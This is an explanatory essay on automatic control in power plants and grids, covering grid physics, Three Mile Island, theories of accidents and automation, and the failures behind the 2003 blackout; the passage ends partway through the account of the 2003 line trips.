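# Algorithms that run power plants and grids, and how they fail when operators cannot follow them

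## How power plants and grids are controlled

An electric power system consists of generators, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry their output over long distances, the distribution networks that bring it to buildings, and the equipment that uses it, which engineers call load. Automatic controllers run much of this system. Some are large programs in a control centre, but most are small devices in a substation or beside a generator that measure a few local quantities and act when one goes outside its set limits. Nearly all controllers use fixed logic, meaning rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as "disconnect if voltage exceeds this value". Learned controllers, which are trained on data or in simulation, are newer and much less common. Most of the serious accidents under automatic control since the 1970s involved fixed logic and no machine learning.

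Operators, the people on shift in the control rooms of power plants and grids, supervise all this. A grid operator, by contrast, is the organisation responsible for keeping a transmission network in balance and within its limits. An algorithm is opaque when the operator cannot work out, in the time available, why it acts as it does, whatever the cause. Even a very simple rule can be opaque in this sense, and one-line rules have helped cause blackouts across whole regions.

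### Balance, frequency and voltage

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid in the United States, traces the difficulty of running a grid to two facts. First, large quantities of electricity are hard to store economically, although battery storage is growing, so generators must produce electricity at the moment people use it. Second, alternating current spreads over every available path between generators and loads, so operators cannot simply send it down a chosen line. When a line drops out, its share of the flow immediately shifts to neighbouring lines, even if they lack the capacity to carry it.

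All the large rotating generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and engineers often describe the whole as one machine. Its speed is the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The machine speeds up when generators put in more power than customers draw and slows down when they put in less. FERC gives the example of a large generator failing in Kentucky, which makes frequency dip from Miami to Toronto. Because frequency is practically the same everywhere on the network, a meter in any wall socket will show whether the whole interconnection is in balance, though not where an imbalance started.

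Voltage is a local matter. It differs from substation to substation, and it depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. In an alternating-current circuit both voltage and current reverse direction many times a second. Where they rise and fall together, all the power flows one way and does work, and this is active power. Motors, transformers and the lines themselves also build up electric and magnetic fields, which absorb energy during one part of the cycle and return it in the next, and this shifts the current out of step with the voltage. For a voltage V, a current I and an angle φ between them:

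P = V × I × cos φ (active power, in watts)

Q = V × I × sin φ (reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive)

Voltage times current (V × I) is apparent power, measured in volt-amperes, and wires and generators have to be large enough to carry all of it. FERC illustrates the difference between real and reactive power with three people rolling a heavy ball across a slope. Two push it forward. The third only keeps it from rolling downhill, but the other two couldn't get it across without that help.

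Reactive power does not travel far, so each area has to produce or absorb its own. Too little of it makes voltage fall and, in the extreme, collapse. Too much raises voltage beyond what the insulation can withstand, and current arcs through the air. A grid can therefore fail because of voltage problems even when it has plenty of generation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the official inquiry into the blackout of August 2003, explained that transmission lines consume much reactive power under heavy load and produce it under light load. Low voltage is thus mostly a danger when demand is high, and high voltage when demand is low.

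### The first five seconds

When a large generator fails, customers keep drawing the same power. For a moment, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slow down. Engineers describe this stored energy with an inertia constant, H, the number of seconds a machine could deliver its full rated output from its rotation alone. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives values of 2 to 7 seconds for typical plants.

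If the connected machines have a total rating S, they hold H × S of energy at the nominal frequency f0. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so a small percentage drop in frequency releases about twice that percentage of the store. Setting the energy released each second equal to the missing power ΔP gives the initial rate of fall, in a simple form of what engineers call the swing equation:

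df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

In a 50 Hz system with 30,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of connected machines and an average inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts (MW) of generation makes frequency fall by about 0.21 Hz per second (50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 30,000)). If nothing responded, frequency would be 1 Hz low after about five seconds.

Denholm and colleagues work through nearly the same case at 60 Hz, with thirty 1,000 MW generators, one of which fails. Frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. At that level, automatic equipment in most of the United States starts cutting off customers. Industrial motors help because they draw less power as they slow down, but in this example the whole response of the load adds only 0.4 seconds. A loss of 2,000 MW leaves about one second before the cutoffs start, and a loss of 500 MW leaves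 more than six. On a grid twice the size, the same 1,000 MW failure leaves roughly twice as long.

No operator can notice an alarm, work out what has failed and order a remedy within five seconds, even in a reformed control room. Any response needed in that time must therefore be automatic.

The window may also shrink because solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters. These are software-controlled power electronics that do not inherently supply inertia. Halving H in the equation makes frequency fall twice as fast. Denholm and colleagues do not consider this much of a barrier, because inverters can also react to a falling frequency many times faster than steam valves can, so a grid with many of them needs less inertia. That seems right about frequency, but a response that the physics of a spinning shaft used to provide now depends on software settings,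 which somebody has to choose and somebody else has to know about.

### Layers of control, from milliseconds to hours

The fastest layer consists of protection relays, each of which measures current, voltage or frequency at its own location. When a reading passes the relay's set limit, the relay signals a circuit breaker within fractions of a second to disconnect ("trip") a line, transformer or generator. Many relays reconnect a line after a preset delay, since the fault is often temporary, and disconnect it for good if the fault persists. Backup relays wait a little longer and then disconnect a larger part of the network. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as frequency falls. Remedial action schemes use more elaborate automatic logic that trips lines, generators or load after a defined event to keep the rest of the grid stable.

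An ordinary relay protects its own piece of equipment and has no information about what the rest of the grid can withstand. A cascade can therefore start even when every relay works as intended. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how one overloaded element trips and its flow shifts to other lines and transformers, which may then overload and trip in turn.

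The controls on the generators themselves act within seconds. A governor measures the speed of the shaft and opens the steam or water valve when the shaft slows. Early governors did this with spinning metal balls that swung in and out with the speed. Electronic sensors have largely replaced the balls, but the valves still take time to move, and a governor can only help if its generator is running below full output. The automatic voltage regulator raises or lowers the generator's reactive output to keep voltage on a schedule that the grid operator sets in advance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards. According to its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), governors work independently of the control room and much faster. They stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal.

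Automatic generation control, a program at the control centre, adjusts many generators over seconds to minutes. It works from a single number, the area control error, which combines two deviations: how far the area's exchange of power with its neighbours is off schedule, and how far frequency is off its nominal value. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is drawing 310, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The excess import counts as −10 MW. The area's share of the duty to bring frequency down, at 50 MW for each tenth of a hertz, counts as +5 MW. The sum is −5 MW, so the area should generate more even though frequency is already too high. This is correct because the area's 10 MW shortfall is larger than its 5 MW duty to lower frequency. But an operator who looked only at frequency would think it wrong, even though the formula has just two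 terms.

Dispatch, the choice of which plants run and at what output, is slower still. Grid operators call first on the generators with the lowest costs, or the lowest bids where owners compete, unless network limits require a more expensive one. They set hourly schedules and adjust them within the hour. In regions with wholesale markets, optimisation software recalculates the cheapest workable combination of plants every few minutes.

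Anderson and colleagues report that automation covers only a small share of the work in transmission control rooms. People carry out most control actions, agreeing on them verbally with other control centres and with field crews, who sometimes drive to a remote site and turn a crank. Automatic equipment acts alone in the first seconds, but people still make most of the deliberate decisions in the minutes and hours before and after.

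American operators mostly come from line and substation crews or from naval reactors, and seldom from engineering schools. Anderson and colleagues describe how, under pressure, operators recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action that would fit, run it through in their heads and check it with software, rather than listing options and comparing them. This method works well when the disturbance is familiar and the instruments are accurate, but much less well when either condition is missing.

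A power plant has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Its control system measures temperature, pressure, flow and water level. For each controlled quantity, a feedback loop compares the reading with a set point and adjusts a valve or pump to reduce the difference. Separate protective logic shuts down the turbine, boiler or reactor when a reading passes a limit. Operators choose set points, start and stop equipment, and take over by hand when a loop malfunctions. They cannot see inside a boiler or reactor, so they judge its condition almost entirely from instruments, often the same ones that feed the controllers.

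### What operators can see of a grid

A grid's instruments are spread over thousands of square kilometres. A telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from substations and carries commands back. Most SCADA systems poll their measuring points one after another, every two to six seconds according to NERC, so the measurements are always slightly old and taken at slightly different times. A disturbance like the one in the worked example can reach the load-shedding threshold between two scans.

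Raw telemetry also has gaps and errors. The state estimator is software that computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. It starts from a model of the network, including which switches are open, and searches for the set of voltages and phase angles that best fits the readings. In the usual textbook form it minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that the model predicts for that measurement if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ is the expected error of the instrument. A poor meter thus counts for less than a good one, and a reading that disagrees with all the others stands out as probably false. The weak point is the model. If it has a line in service that is actually out, the best fit may be a wrong picture, or the calculation may not settle on any answer at all.

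The estimate feeds contingency analysis, a program that removes elements from the model, typically one at a time, and computes whether the rest would stay within their limits. Operators use it to check the N-1 criterion, the central rule of grid operation, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of any one element, including the most important. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and make it able to survive the next-worst loss. Operators cannot act in the two seconds after a failure, so they set up the system beforehand to survive that period without their help.

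NERC's standards require transmission operators, the companies that run the lines, to assess reliability every 30 minutes. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators in practice do this every five minutes, which leaves staff time to repair the model if one of the programs fails to solve.

N-1 covers one loss at a time. Some grid operators also prepare for two at once, for instance where a single lightning strike could take out two lines that share a tower. How many do so is unclear, because the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote "a few areas" and FERC, in an otherwise almost identical passage, wrote "most". N-1 gives little protection against a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, unless somebody has anticipated that combination. FERC warns of this risk with inverters, because their controls could disconnect many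 of them together after a single fault.

The software behind these checks fails fairly often. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 company-reported losses of functions in energy management systems (EMS), the control-centre programs that include SCADA and the state estimator. The median loss lasted about an hour, and 103 involved the state estimator or contingency analysis. None led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. The yearly count fell from 88 to 58, but the reporting rule changed in 2019 and, according to NERC, companies appear to have stopped reporting partial failures. Losing the state estimator for an hour is harmless on a quiet day but dangerous if lines start to fail during that hour. Three years without such a coincidence is weak evidence of how often to expect one.

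### Four ways in which logic becomes opaque

The accidents that follow sort into four groups, according to why operators could not follow what the automatic equipment was doing.

Even when the control logic is sound and perhaps familiar, the display may fail or mislead, leaving the operator to work from a frozen screen, a faulty instrument or a grid model with the wrong power lines in it. Too much information has much the same effect. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that modelling errors can hide a condition that requires action.

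The control rules an operator needs to know may belong to another company. FERC counts about 101 organisations in the United States that balance supply and demand, 174 that operate transmission and 1,054 that operate generators. Their relays, regulators and inverters have settings that neighbouring companies may never have seen, and large customers have their own protective equipment. An operator can therefore lack a rule that an engineer at another company could perhaps explain in a minute.

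The controller may be a machine-learned model with no readable rules to consult. This is the only difficulty specific to machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) surveys a large body of research on such methods, though Cassiadoro and colleagues knew of very little that had been validated and used on a live grid by 2021.

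Operators can also be unable to follow control logic because it acts too fast. Even when a relay in the operator's own substation follows a one-line rule and every display is working, the operator cannot follow its action during the critical half-second. Engineers can reconstruct the action from recordings afterwards, but that is too late to help the operator during the event.

An accident can belong to more than one group. A neighbour's relay, for example, is both unfamiliar and fast. The groups are kept separate because their remedies have little in common. Better alarms don't help with a trip that is over in a tenth of a second, so engineers have to choose and test the relay's setting beforehand. If only another company knows the setting, that company needs to disclose it. Disclosure may not be enough for a learned controller, because even an owner with access to every parameter may be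 unable to explain why it acted.

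## Three Mile Island and the theories of accidents that followed

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor. In this design, a closed loop of water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils water in a second loop, and the steam drives the turbine. The water in the first loop is far hotter than its ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only because it is kept at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. A tank called the pressuriser maintains that pressure. It holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high.

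Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The automatic equipment worked as designed. The turbine tripped, the relief valve opened as pressure rose, and within about eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay heats a core even after shutdown, so the fuel still needed cooling. Pressure soon fell to the point where the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

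### What the operators saw

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and it reconstructed what the operators saw in the control room. A lamp on the panel was lit while electric power held the relief valve open. When the power went off, the lamp went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve, and no instrument showed the valve's position directly.

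The operators had other clues. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but a valve there had leaked for weeks and they were used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. One operator told the commission he had wanted to throw the alarm panel away.

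About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency cooling, called high-pressure injection, which pumped in roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The reactor needed this water, but about two and a half minutes later the operators shut down one injection pump and reduced the flow from the other to a trickle.

The operators thought too much water was being injected because the level in the pressuriser was rising fast. No gauge measured the level in the reactor itself, so they inferred it from the pressuriser level. This normally works, but not when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the loop was emptying. The operators' training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because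 without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure.

The main coolant pumps later began to shake from pumping steam along with water, and the operators shut those down too. The water then fell below the top of the core, which overheated. At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived. About half the core had melted, though the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

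In this accident fixed logic produced the right action, and people overrode it because they could not see the condition that had triggered it. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling water running, but it also criticised their training, the control room, the companies and the federal regulator.

The regulator then required plants to show relief-valve positions directly and to display how close the coolant was to boiling. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that operators could act correctly before they knew which accident was happening. These changes were sensible remedies for a misleading display.

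### Perrow's two variables

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry condensing the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow doubts that such remedies can be enough. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

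Perrow calls this a system accident and traces it to two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The essay *When accidents are normal* quotes the book's definition, which covers interactions "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, while an assembly line is "linear". Perrow's signs of complexity include shared connections, feedback loops, interacting controls, and indirect information about what is going on. The Three Mile Island pressuriser gauge is a fair example of the last.

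Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Operators cannot delay the process, its steps come in a fixed order, and the only backups are those the designers thought to include. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a teacher is ill, someone else can take the class or it can meet next week.

Perrow's chart sorts industries by complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants are in the far corner of the complex, tightly coupled quarter, which also includes chemical plants, aircraft and space missions. Power grids, dams and railways are in the linear, tightly coupled quarter. When a dam fails, for example, people can't stop the failure, but they can easily understand what happened.

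The position of grids on Perrow's chart looks doubtful. When a line trips, its flow shifts to other lines, often ones with another company's relay settings. This interaction is outside any planned sequence, and it has become harder to follow as ownership has split among more companies and inverters have spread. If grids belong nearer the nuclear plants on the chart, Perrow's theory applies to them more strongly than he thought.

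The book's title calls system accidents "normal" because they are always possible in a complex and tightly coupled system, though they are rare because several things must go wrong in just the right combination. Perrow separates them from the far more common accidents in which a component fails or people make large, avoidable mistakes, and puts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in that second class. He concludes that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, trying harder will not make it safe enough, and society should abandon it, shrink it or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign sometimes works. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

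The theory also contains a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the people next to the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both at once, and saw no solution except a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

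### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, objected in 1999 that Perrow's terms are too loose to test. Perrow lists features but gives no way to measure them, so he placed industries on the chart by his own judgement. After an accident, it is easy to decide that the system was complex. Perrow points to a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in petroleum plants and supported the theory. The study answers part of the objection, but only for one industry.

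Hopkins also argued that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, and the history supports him. In September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut the emergency injection. The leak did little harm because the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer later warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. The warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Perrow writes that the designers had not conceived that steam voids could give operators misleading information, but at least one of the manufacturer's engineers had understood the danger more than a year before the accident.

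A defender of Perrow can reply that large organisations always lose some memoranda, and that a plant is unsafe if it depends on none being lost. This argument is reasonable, but it is about organisations rather than the physical interactions of parts, and it makes the accident much less inevitable than the book suggests.

### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined automation from the operator's point of view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers make errors too, though they often regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. They also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest work, which is watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs.

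Both parts of that job suffer because the operator no longer controls the process day to day. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-judged actions, but after years of only watching can end up controlling it like a novice, who overshoots, corrects and sends it into oscillation. An out-of-practice operator must also wait to see what each action does, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a misjudged correction. Because operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than average, but lack of practice leaves them with less.

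Operators' knowledge fades in the same way, and classroom teaching does not replace it, because people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system has not had that time to prepare.

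Automated systems are hard to monitor. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so plants need alarms to detect problems, and somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

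Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operators have no good basis for deciding that either. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The passage was about computers following written rules, but the reasoning applies however the computer got its rules.

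Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time operators have. Where a process can safely run on for several minutes, people can diagnose the fault and shut it down. Where failure takes seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever the cost. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Bainbridge and Perrow agree on this point. If operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. The best automated systems may need the largest training budgets, because their operators get the least practice.

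The paper is only five pages long and draws on laboratory studies, flight-deck research and observation of process plants. Psychologists have since tested parts of it on operators. It only partly fits Three Mile Island. The crew there had to diagnose a rare fault from poor indications, as Bainbridge describes, but they went wrong by following a rule they had learned too well, and more practice at manual control would not have helped.

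### The high-reliability reply

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* describes how she, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, set out in the mid-1980s to learn how they do it. The group studied air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. La Porte and Paula Consolini published the group's reply to Perrow in 1991 as *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*.

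They argued that good organisations resolve the dilemma of central and local control by switching between the two. In quiet periods the formal hierarchy decides. When the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, and in an emergency everyone moves to a rehearsed role. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. These organisations also train constantly and keep spare capacity, and their members routinely report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

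The high-reliability school later found a harder test in California, which broke up its electricity monopolies in the late 1990s and put a new organization, the California Independent System Operator, in charge of the high-voltage grid. Generators, which the utilities had largely owned, now sold their power in a market. Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004), in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, argue that both Perrow's theory and the early high-reliability research would have predicted a collapse in reliability. The state did run short of power in 2000 and 2001, and the rolling blackouts became notorious.

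The blackouts were smaller than commonly thought. They occurred on six days in 2001 and lasted no more than 30 hours in total. The grid operator cut between 300 and 1,000 MW at a time, which added up to just over 14,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what the state used in half an hour. Schulman and colleagues credit the control room with limiting the blackouts.

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman watched that control room for several years and described its work in *High Reliability Management* (2008). They sort conditions by how volatile the grid is and how many options the operators have. When the grid is calm and reserves are plentiful, operators work "just in case". When the grid is volatile but they have many options, they work "just in time", assembling a solution minutes or seconds before they need it. When options run short and volatility stays high, they work "just for now", the state they most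 want to leave, in which patching one problem risks causing another. In the last resort, "just this way", the grid operator declares an emergency and reduces volatility by command, for instance by ordering rolling blackouts. A nuclear plant tries to keep everything steady, while *Transitioning to Autonomy*, Schulman's 2015 slides for a NASA workshop, describes the grid control room as keeping its output steady by constantly varying how it works.

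This is good evidence that skilled people can hold a complicated grid together through a long shortage, but weaker evidence against Perrow. A shortage gives hours or days of warning, while a system accident is a surprise. The California operators could also gain time with planned blackouts, which a crew cannot arrange in the middle of a cascade. The early studies chose organisations because they were already reliable and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Roberts concedes that the school may have missed the wider system by studying units inside organisations. In September 2011 a cascade blacked out San Diego, which is in the same grid operator's territory.

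### An algorithm the control room could not follow

In October 2004 the California grid operator installed a least-cost dispatch program that ran every five minutes. It used no machine learning, and one of its stated purposes was to reduce the need for dispatchers' judgement.

Some early errors were easy to catch. Schulman mentions an instruction for 5 million MW, well over a hundred times the state's usual demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and for some dispatches the operators could no longer understand the program's logic. Plant owners complained that the program was raising and lowering their units' output too much. The operators worked around the problem by entering a deliberately wrong demand forecast, chosen so that the program would produce the dispatch they wanted. The software engineers then studied these false forecasts and used them to tune the program.

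A larger system followed, built around a day-ahead market with some 3,000 pricing points and a state estimator. Its designers tried to write the operators' contingency plans into the software as if-then rules, and the grid operator introduced everything at once, which left no easy way to go back. The new system responded faster than the old one, but operators took longer to find the cause of a bad dispatch. A difference of a single megawatt could now matter, which one operator called "beyond the detectability of the operator". Another complained that the system left no spare megawatts to help with except the reserves.

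The harm Schulman reports is erratic dispatch and diverted attention, and the slides do not mention customers losing power. They are also one researcher's account, and Schulman belongs to the school that thinks operators matter most. Still, the case shows that an opaque fixed-logic program was in daily use on a large grid, and that people coped by feeding it false inputs. The workaround succeeded because the operators still knew what a sensible dispatch looked like. By Bainbridge's argument, later operators who had always worked with the program would know this less well.

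### Sagan's comparison

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between the two schools by examining accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. In one case, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a precaution. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only a communications link had failed. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both the radar and its backup, and the accident could have looked like the start of a war.

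Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also strengthened Perrow's argument by giving two reasons why organisations fail to learn. People can attend to only so much, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests. As a result, training becomes ineffective and lessons from accidents are lost. The lost warning from Davis-Besse fits Sagan's explanation better than it fits Perrow's original account. Sagan later argued that added backups and safety devices can do more harm than good, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest.

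The comparison is less decisive than Perrow makes it sound. None of Sagan's incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so a believer in high reliability can count every near miss as a success. The two schools disagree partly about how much of a clean record is due to luck, and the absence of accidents can't settle that. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, faults both schools for confusing reliability with safety.

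### What each theory predicts about an opaque algorithm

None of these writers had learned controllers in mind, so applying their theories to such controllers is inference.

In Perrow's theory, an opaque algorithm is one more poorly understood control that interacts with the others. If it also trims reserves, or acts faster than operators can, it tightens the coupling. This would usually make no difference, but on rare occasions the algorithm's action would combine with an unrelated small fault to cause an accident that no one had imagined. Neither training nor a second algorithm monitoring the first would reliably prevent it. The useful precautions would be reserves, delays, and barriers that stop a failure from spreading. Perrow's account of the year 2000 computer problem shows the value of such barriers, because many small systems failed, some at power plants, but the failures stayed isolated.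 The prediction's weakness is that years without an accident would not count against it. The theory also offers no clear prediction for cases where one algorithm replaces a dozen older controls, since that might make a plant simpler.

Bainbridge's argument suggests that a controller's failures become more dangerous as they become rarer. Operators stay in practice if the controller fails every week, but if it fails once in ten years, the people who must take over a plant in trouble will never have run it by hand and won't know its current state. Researchers can test this by measuring how well operators take over after different lengths of time without manual control.

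According to the high-reliability school, an algorithm's effect on reliability depends on the task and on how the organisation introduces it. Schulman expects automation to improve reliability where there are few variables, conditions are steady, and the process needs fast action and gives fast feedback. Automation is riskier where there are many variables, conditions change, and predicting what the system will do takes experience. A grid operator should therefore introduce such software piece by piece, keep the ability to reverse the change, and slow some automatic actions to the speed of human judgement.

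A protection relay that monitors one current and opens one breaker easily passes Schulman's test, and Bainbridge would also leave a job that fast to a machine. But one network can have thousands of these relays, with settings chosen by hundreds of companies, and of the three theories only Perrow's deals directly with how they might affect each other.

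## The North American blackouts of 2003 and 2011

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across eight American states and Ontario. On 8 September 2011 another cut power to San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico. Both grids ran on fixed logic. In 2003 the alarm software stopped without anyone noticing, so operators were unaware of the problem during the hour or so they had to deal with it. The 2011 disturbance lasted only eleven minutes. The grid's automatic schemes worked as designed, but two of them together blacked out San Diego, which would probably have kept its power otherwise.

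### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

The 2003 blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron. The day was hot but not unusual, and demand was below the company's record. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes simulations showing that, as of 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 single failures. But Cleveland was close to running short of reactive power. FirstEnergy had not done the studies that would have shown this, and at 13:31 it lost Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator that had been supporting the city's voltage.

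FirstEnergy's control room used XA/21, an energy management system that had been in service since 1995 and was by then sold by General Electric. An alarm program compared readings from substations with their limits and alerted the operators when something changed. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The program then got stuck processing one event, and new readings accumulated until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. The system did not warn the operators that the alarm program had failed, so they saw no new alarms, just as they would have on a healthy grid.

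The Task Force described the stall but not the programming fault behind it. The journalist Kevin Poulsen interviewed General Electric staff and reported the fault in *Tracking the Blackout Bug*, published by SecurityFocus in April 2004. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two programs use the same data at the same moment. Suppose a shared list holds seven alarms and two programs each try to add one. Each reads the count as seven, writes its alarm into the eighth place, and sets the count to eight, so one alarm overwrites the other. If one program had finished before the other began, the list would hold nine.

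A coding error in the XA/21 software let two programs write to the same data at once. Programmers normally prevent this with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. The data became corrupted, and the alarm program went into an endless loop.

The fault occurred only when the two programs collided within a window of milliseconds. General Electric told Poulsen that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. The company's engineers took about eight weeks to find it, and reproduced it by slowing the code while feeding it alarms. More testing before the sale might well have missed it. But a separate program that checked every minute whether the alarm program was still finishing its work would have caught the stall, whatever the cause. FirstEnergy's staff told the Task Force that the alarms had failed before, though not in this way, so the utility had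 reason to want such a check.

When the main server failed at 14:41, the system moved all its programs to the backup, including the stalled one, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that usually refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so. The pens on several paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line.

Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff. They restarted the main server by 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every program was running, and thought they had solved the problem. The alarm program was running, but it was still stuck. The computer staff had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether the alarms were back. No operator told the computer staff until 15:42 that alarms were missing.

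### A regional check left switched off

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, should have been a backup. FirstEnergy's system was still sending it correct data. But at 12:15 MISO's state estimator produced a poor fit, because its model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the timer back on.

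MISO staff noticed this at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the program failed again. The model still showed another line, in southern Ohio, as in service, although it had tripped at 14:02. When an engineer asked about that line, a MISO operator wrongly said it was working. Twenty minutes later, the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. The state estimator and contingency analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

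MISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened in FirstEnergy's territory, but its software listed them by breaker, and operators had to look up which line each one belonged to. They did not learn until that evening, when they went through the log, that FirstEnergy's first major line had tripped.

### Phone calls that the operators discounted

FirstEnergy lost three of its 345-kilovolt (kV) lines within 36 minutes. Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05:41 while carrying 44% of its rated load, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32:03 at 88%, and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35 at 93% of its emergency rating. Each line tripped because it touched a tree that had grown too tall beneath it, not because it was overloaded. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) places the responsibility on the organisations that should have kept the lines clear.

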